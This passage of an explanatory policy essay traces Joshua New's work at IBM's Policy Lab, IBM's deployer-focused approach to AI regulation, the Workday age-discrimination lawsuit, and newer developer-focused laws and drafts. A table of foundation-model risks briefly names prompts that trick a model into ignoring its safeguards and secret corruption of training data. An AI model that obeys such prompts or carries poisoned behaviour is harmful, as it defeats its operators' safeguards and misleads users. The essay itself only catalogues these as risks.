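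In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim against Workday. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

In June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday could be directly liable under California law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin also let plaintiffs proceed with a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as medical leave. Workday says its technology looks only at qualifications, not protected traits, Claims Journal reported. But as New and Castro's jobs website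 shows, software can ignore a trait and still discriminate through a proxy for it.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says applicants described the same results whether they applied to the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature or to nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

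## What did he do at IBM, and what came after?

New was a technology policy executive at IBM. He probably joined in late 2019 or later, since ITIF's list of his publications runs until that November. He was there by 2023, when he co-wrote the company's guide to foundation models. According to his U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography, he worked on telecommunications, AI, data, emerging technologies and the environment. He was also a senior fellow of the IBM Policy Lab, the company's forum for publishing policy proposals.

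### The IBM Policy Lab

IBM launched the Lab on 22 January 2020 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, promising "bold, actionable policy recommendations" (IBM, 2020). Like a small think tank, the Lab publishes papers, commissions opinion polls and consults outside academics and policy specialists.

The Lab's directors came from Government and Regulatory Affairs, the office that represents IBM to lawmakers and regulators and whose work the company describes as "worldwide policy advocacy". Ryan Hagemann directed the Lab from Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc from Brussels, where he led the office's European Union team. IBM has a long-standing policy against political contributions, so it relies on papers, testimony and meetings to influence governments.

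New had the same job title as Hagemann, so he probably worked in the same office. The team list in IBM's *Government and Regulatory Affairs*, which seems to date from 2024, doesn't include New. This is weak evidence that he worked elsewhere, because the list has only nine names, most of them senior managers, and doesn't include Hagemann either.

Hagemann had also come from think tanks. He had directed technology policy at the Niskanen Center, and New and Castro had quoted him in their 2018 report. An undated BBB National Programs biography, *Ryan Hagemann*, gives his later title as IBM's global AI policy issue lead.

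The Center had many corporate funders and said that none of them influenced its conclusions. At IBM, New worked for a company that sold the technology he wrote about. Fortune (2020) reported that IBM had staked its future on AI and cloud services but had yet to see significant revenue growth from them. The Lab's papers set out IBM's position, so New's name on one shows that he helped make the company's case, but it doesn't show whether he would have made the same case elsewhere.

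Company authors do have some advantages, since they can find out how customers use a system and which tests are practical. A company's proposal is also more credible when it would burden the company itself, so it matters who would bear the burden of the rules IBM wanted.

### Precision regulation

IBM had settled on its general approach by the time of the Lab's launch. In *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Hagemann and Leclerc argued that rules should vary with the risk of each use of AI and with each company's role. They wanted companies to do five things:

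- put a senior official in charge of AI ethics
- assess how much harm each system could do, in more depth for riskier uses
- tell people what an AI system is for, without having to reveal source code
- explain decisions that could significantly affect someone
- test for bias before and after a system goes into use

In a poll that IBM commissioned, 62 per cent of Americans preferred "precision regulation" of technology, while less than 10 per cent supported broad regulation. The word "precision" probably increased support for the first option because it sounds favourable.

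Part of this paper closely matches New's earlier work, though he is not credited as an author. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted the companies that own or run important systems to give consumers information about confidence measures, procedural regularity and error analysis. All three were among the controls in New and Castro's report. Alec Stapp had picked out the same three in his review for Niskanen, Hagemann's former employer, so the idea could have reached IBM without New's help.

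### A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models

New wrote *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models* (2023) with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Francesca Rossi, its global leader for AI ethics. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. IBM's MoLFormer-XL, for example, learned from data about 1.1 billion molecules. It can predict a molecule's shape and properties, and IBM was working with Moderna to use it in designing mRNA medicines.

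Foundation models had made some policymakers doubt that existing rules were adequate. The three accepted in their summary, IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, that the models could amplify old risks and create new ones, such as hallucination, where a model produces false but plausible content. They still thought the best response was a framework that was "risk-based and appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems". Deployers, which New and Castro had called operators, are the organisations that put a system to use.

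The argument for this is that the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. A bank might use a language model to tidy meeting notes and also to help decide who gets a mortgage. The bank chooses both uses and knows who could be hurt by a mistake, while the developer may know neither. Strict rules for the model itself would burden the harmless use as much as the dangerous one.

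The guide makes four requests of policymakers, and IBM's other publications help to explain what the company wanted from each:

- **Promote transparency.** Hagemann and Leclerc had asked for disclosure of when and why companies use AI, in proportion to the risk.
- **Leverage flexible approaches.** IBM favoured shared standards and voluntary certification, which experts can revise faster than a legislature can amend a law. Hagemann and Leclerc suggested that companies meeting recognised standards could get some protection from liability.
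- **Differentiate between different kinds of business models.** A chatbot open to the public creates different risks from a model that a manufacturer uses to inspect its own products. IBM had already published a paper in November 2022 on the different risks of consumer businesses built on data. The distinction also suited IBM, which sells mostly to companies and governments.
- **Carefully study emerging risks.** The three authors wanted policymakers to move quickly to understand and reduce these risks, but to keep the law neutral between technologies.

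Montgomery made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In her prepared remarks, she argued for Congress governing the use of AI in particular settings, "not regulating the technology itself", according to the Washington Examiner's *IBM executive to ask Congress for ‘precision regulation’ of artificial intelligence*.

The mortgage example also shows the main weakness of the argument. The bank can measure how often its system rejects good applicants, but it doesn't know what went into the model unless the developer tells it. This limits how far the bank can meet IBM's first request, which was for transparency. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a study of how much developers disclose, warns that deployers could face legal trouble over models they know little about if new rules put the duty to share information mainly on them.

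### The Ethics Board paper

New also contributed to *Foundation models* (February 2024), a paper by IBM's AI Ethics Board, which Montgomery co-chaired. The paper lists him as one of 25 members of the group behind it, with Montgomery and Rossi as executive sponsors. It does not describe each member's contribution, so New's share of the work is unknown.

The paper is a catalogue of risks for businesses that build or use foundation models. It sorts them by how they relate to earlier kinds of AI:

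| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Earlier AI systems had the same problem | Someone secretly corrupts the training data; personal information ends up in it |
| Amplified | Foundation models make a known problem worse | The training data contains social bias; nobody can verify where the data came from |
| New | The problem comes from the ability to generate content | Hallucination; prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards |

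Much of this is hard to reconcile with a focus on deployers, because several of the risks begin in training, before most deployers are involved. According to the paper, if a developer prepares the data badly, fixing the model after release "might be insufficient for guaranteeing proper behavior". The group also observed that companies may disclose little about their data because they want to protect trade secrets and no standard requirements exist. Both points are good reasons to place some duties on developers.

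The guide is still compatible with the Ethics Board paper, because a company can have good reason to manage a risk that it doesn't want the government to regulate. But the focus on deployers has the same weakness as New and Castro's focus on operators, since a small charity that buys a faulty model has little hope of making the developer fix it.

No other known IBM publication carries New's name. The company's policy website lists many Policy Lab papers without naming their authors, and he may have worked on some of them.

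### How IBM's position compares with New's in 2018

| Question | New and Castro, 2018 | IBM, 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No general duty to publish code or explain decisions; operators choose their own checks | Companies say what a system is for and explain significant decisions, but can keep source code secret |
| Responsibility | Operators; regulators leave developers alone | Mainly deployers, although developers share the duty to test for bias |
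| Regulators | Existing agencies, each in its own sector | Existing bodies and agreed standards, with government spot checks for riskier uses |

The largest difference is over explanations. New and Castro had opposed a general mandate for them. Less than two years later, Hagemann and Leclerc wrote that any AI system on the market should be able to explain a conclusion with significant implications for someone. Even for such conclusions, New and Castro had resisted giving up accuracy for explanations, with some exceptions for government.

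IBM later went further than the 2018 scheme, which let companies keep the results of their checks private unless a regulator asked for them. IBM's Government and Regulatory Affairs page calls for "regular audits of algorithms and public reporting on their impacts". Public reports would help with the hidden bias that the scheme handled badly, because rejected applicants and journalists could see problems that a company preferred not to disclose.

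This doesn't prove that New changed his mind. The guide he signed includes a general call for transparency, and someone could support telling people they are dealing with AI while opposing a right to an explanation.

IBM softened New's earlier position on responsibility but kept most of it. Hagemann and Leclerc said that everyone involved in building or running an AI system had some responsibility to make it fair and secure. This was closer to what Nicol Turner-Lee had argued at the launch of New and Castro's report. The 2023 guide then put the emphasis back on deployers.

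The role proposed for regulators changed least. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted governments to work through existing bodies, such as NIST in the United States, and thought companies could test for bias without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". In its launch announcement, IBM added that governments should spot-check the testing of higher-risk systems, whereas New and Castro had mostly wanted regulators to act after harm occurred.

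### Rules for developers

Lawmakers have since put many duties on the companies that build the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, a category that largely overlaps with foundation models. Most of those rules apply to the model's provider, and organisations that only use a model have no specific obligations for it, according to Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*. IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* lists the company's own Granite models among those the rules cover.

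A simple division between developers and deployers also leaves out companies in the middle. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates companies that provide a foundation model from those that fine-tune it, build it into a product or deploy it. Suppose one company adapts a general model to read medical scans, another builds it into hospital software, and a hospital uses the result. If the adaptation made the model worse at spotting tumours in women, the problem would have started with the first company, not the hospital.

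California and New York have passed transparency laws for developers of foundation models, and the Illinois legislature has passed a similar bill that adds independent third-party audits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for state officials without endorsing a bill, summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a federal law along these lines. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes its main provisions for large developers:

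- Licensed private organisations would audit them twice a year.
- They would have to publish information about their models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.
- They could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The draft would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to set standards and oversee the auditors. It would not let the government veto a model's release, which is consistent with New and Castro's opposition to licensing algorithms before use. But it departs from their approach by requiring developers to undergo checks before anyone has been hurt.

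The case for doing so is strongest when the danger is a catastrophe. Suppose a model could help someone attack a city's water supply. The deployer is then the attacker, whom a rule about impact assessments won't deter, and no penalty afterwards could make up for the deaths. The developer can test for the ability before release and add safeguards. Large developers are also far fewer than deployers, so auditors can examine them more closely.

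New and Castro's own reasoning partly supports this conclusion, since they did not trust market pressure to prevent severe harm. However, they still expected regulators to deal with the operator, which works for a self-driving taxi company with a reputation and money to lose but not for a criminal with a copy of a model.

Developer audits also have limits, because an auditor who examines a language model in a laboratory can't know that an employer will later use it to sort job applications, or that the employer's past hiring was biased. The Obernolte-Trahan draft does not mention discrimination by AI. For three years it would stop states from regulating how companies develop models, but it appears to leave states free to regulate how anyone uses them. Deployers would therefore remain the main target of state rules on hiring and lending, the kinds of decisions that New and Castro mostly wrote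 about.

### IBM's current stance

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants a federal law on AI but has asked for few new restrictions. In an October 2025 interview with Axios, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, he regretted the failure of Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to pause state AI laws. Asked what rules the federal government should impose, Krishna pointed to existing laws, including those on mail fraud and consumer finance, and said they could stop "complete misuse".

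Krishna's position in the interview is close to New and Castro's preference for existing law, and narrower than the audits and public reports on IBM's policy page. Fraud law can punish someone who uses AI to cheat customers, but it does little about a developer that releases a dangerous model without testing it, unless the developer lies about it. Krishna spoke eight months before the Obernolte-Trahan draft was released, so the interview doesn't establish what IBM thinks of that proposal.

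As a developer, IBM gains when the law puts most duties on deployers, but many of those deployers are its customers. It would also find disclosure rules easier to meet than most of its competitors would. Cox, writing as IBM's head of AI models, said in *Open Source Wins* that the company had scored 95 per cent on Stanford's transparency index, 23 points ahead of the next developer.

### After IBM

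The Ethics Board paper of February 2024 is the last dated evidence of New at IBM, and it is unclear when he left. SeedAI, an AI policy nonprofit in Washington, names "Josh New" as its policy director in an undated job notice, *Policy Fellow*, but it is unconfirmed whether he is the same person.
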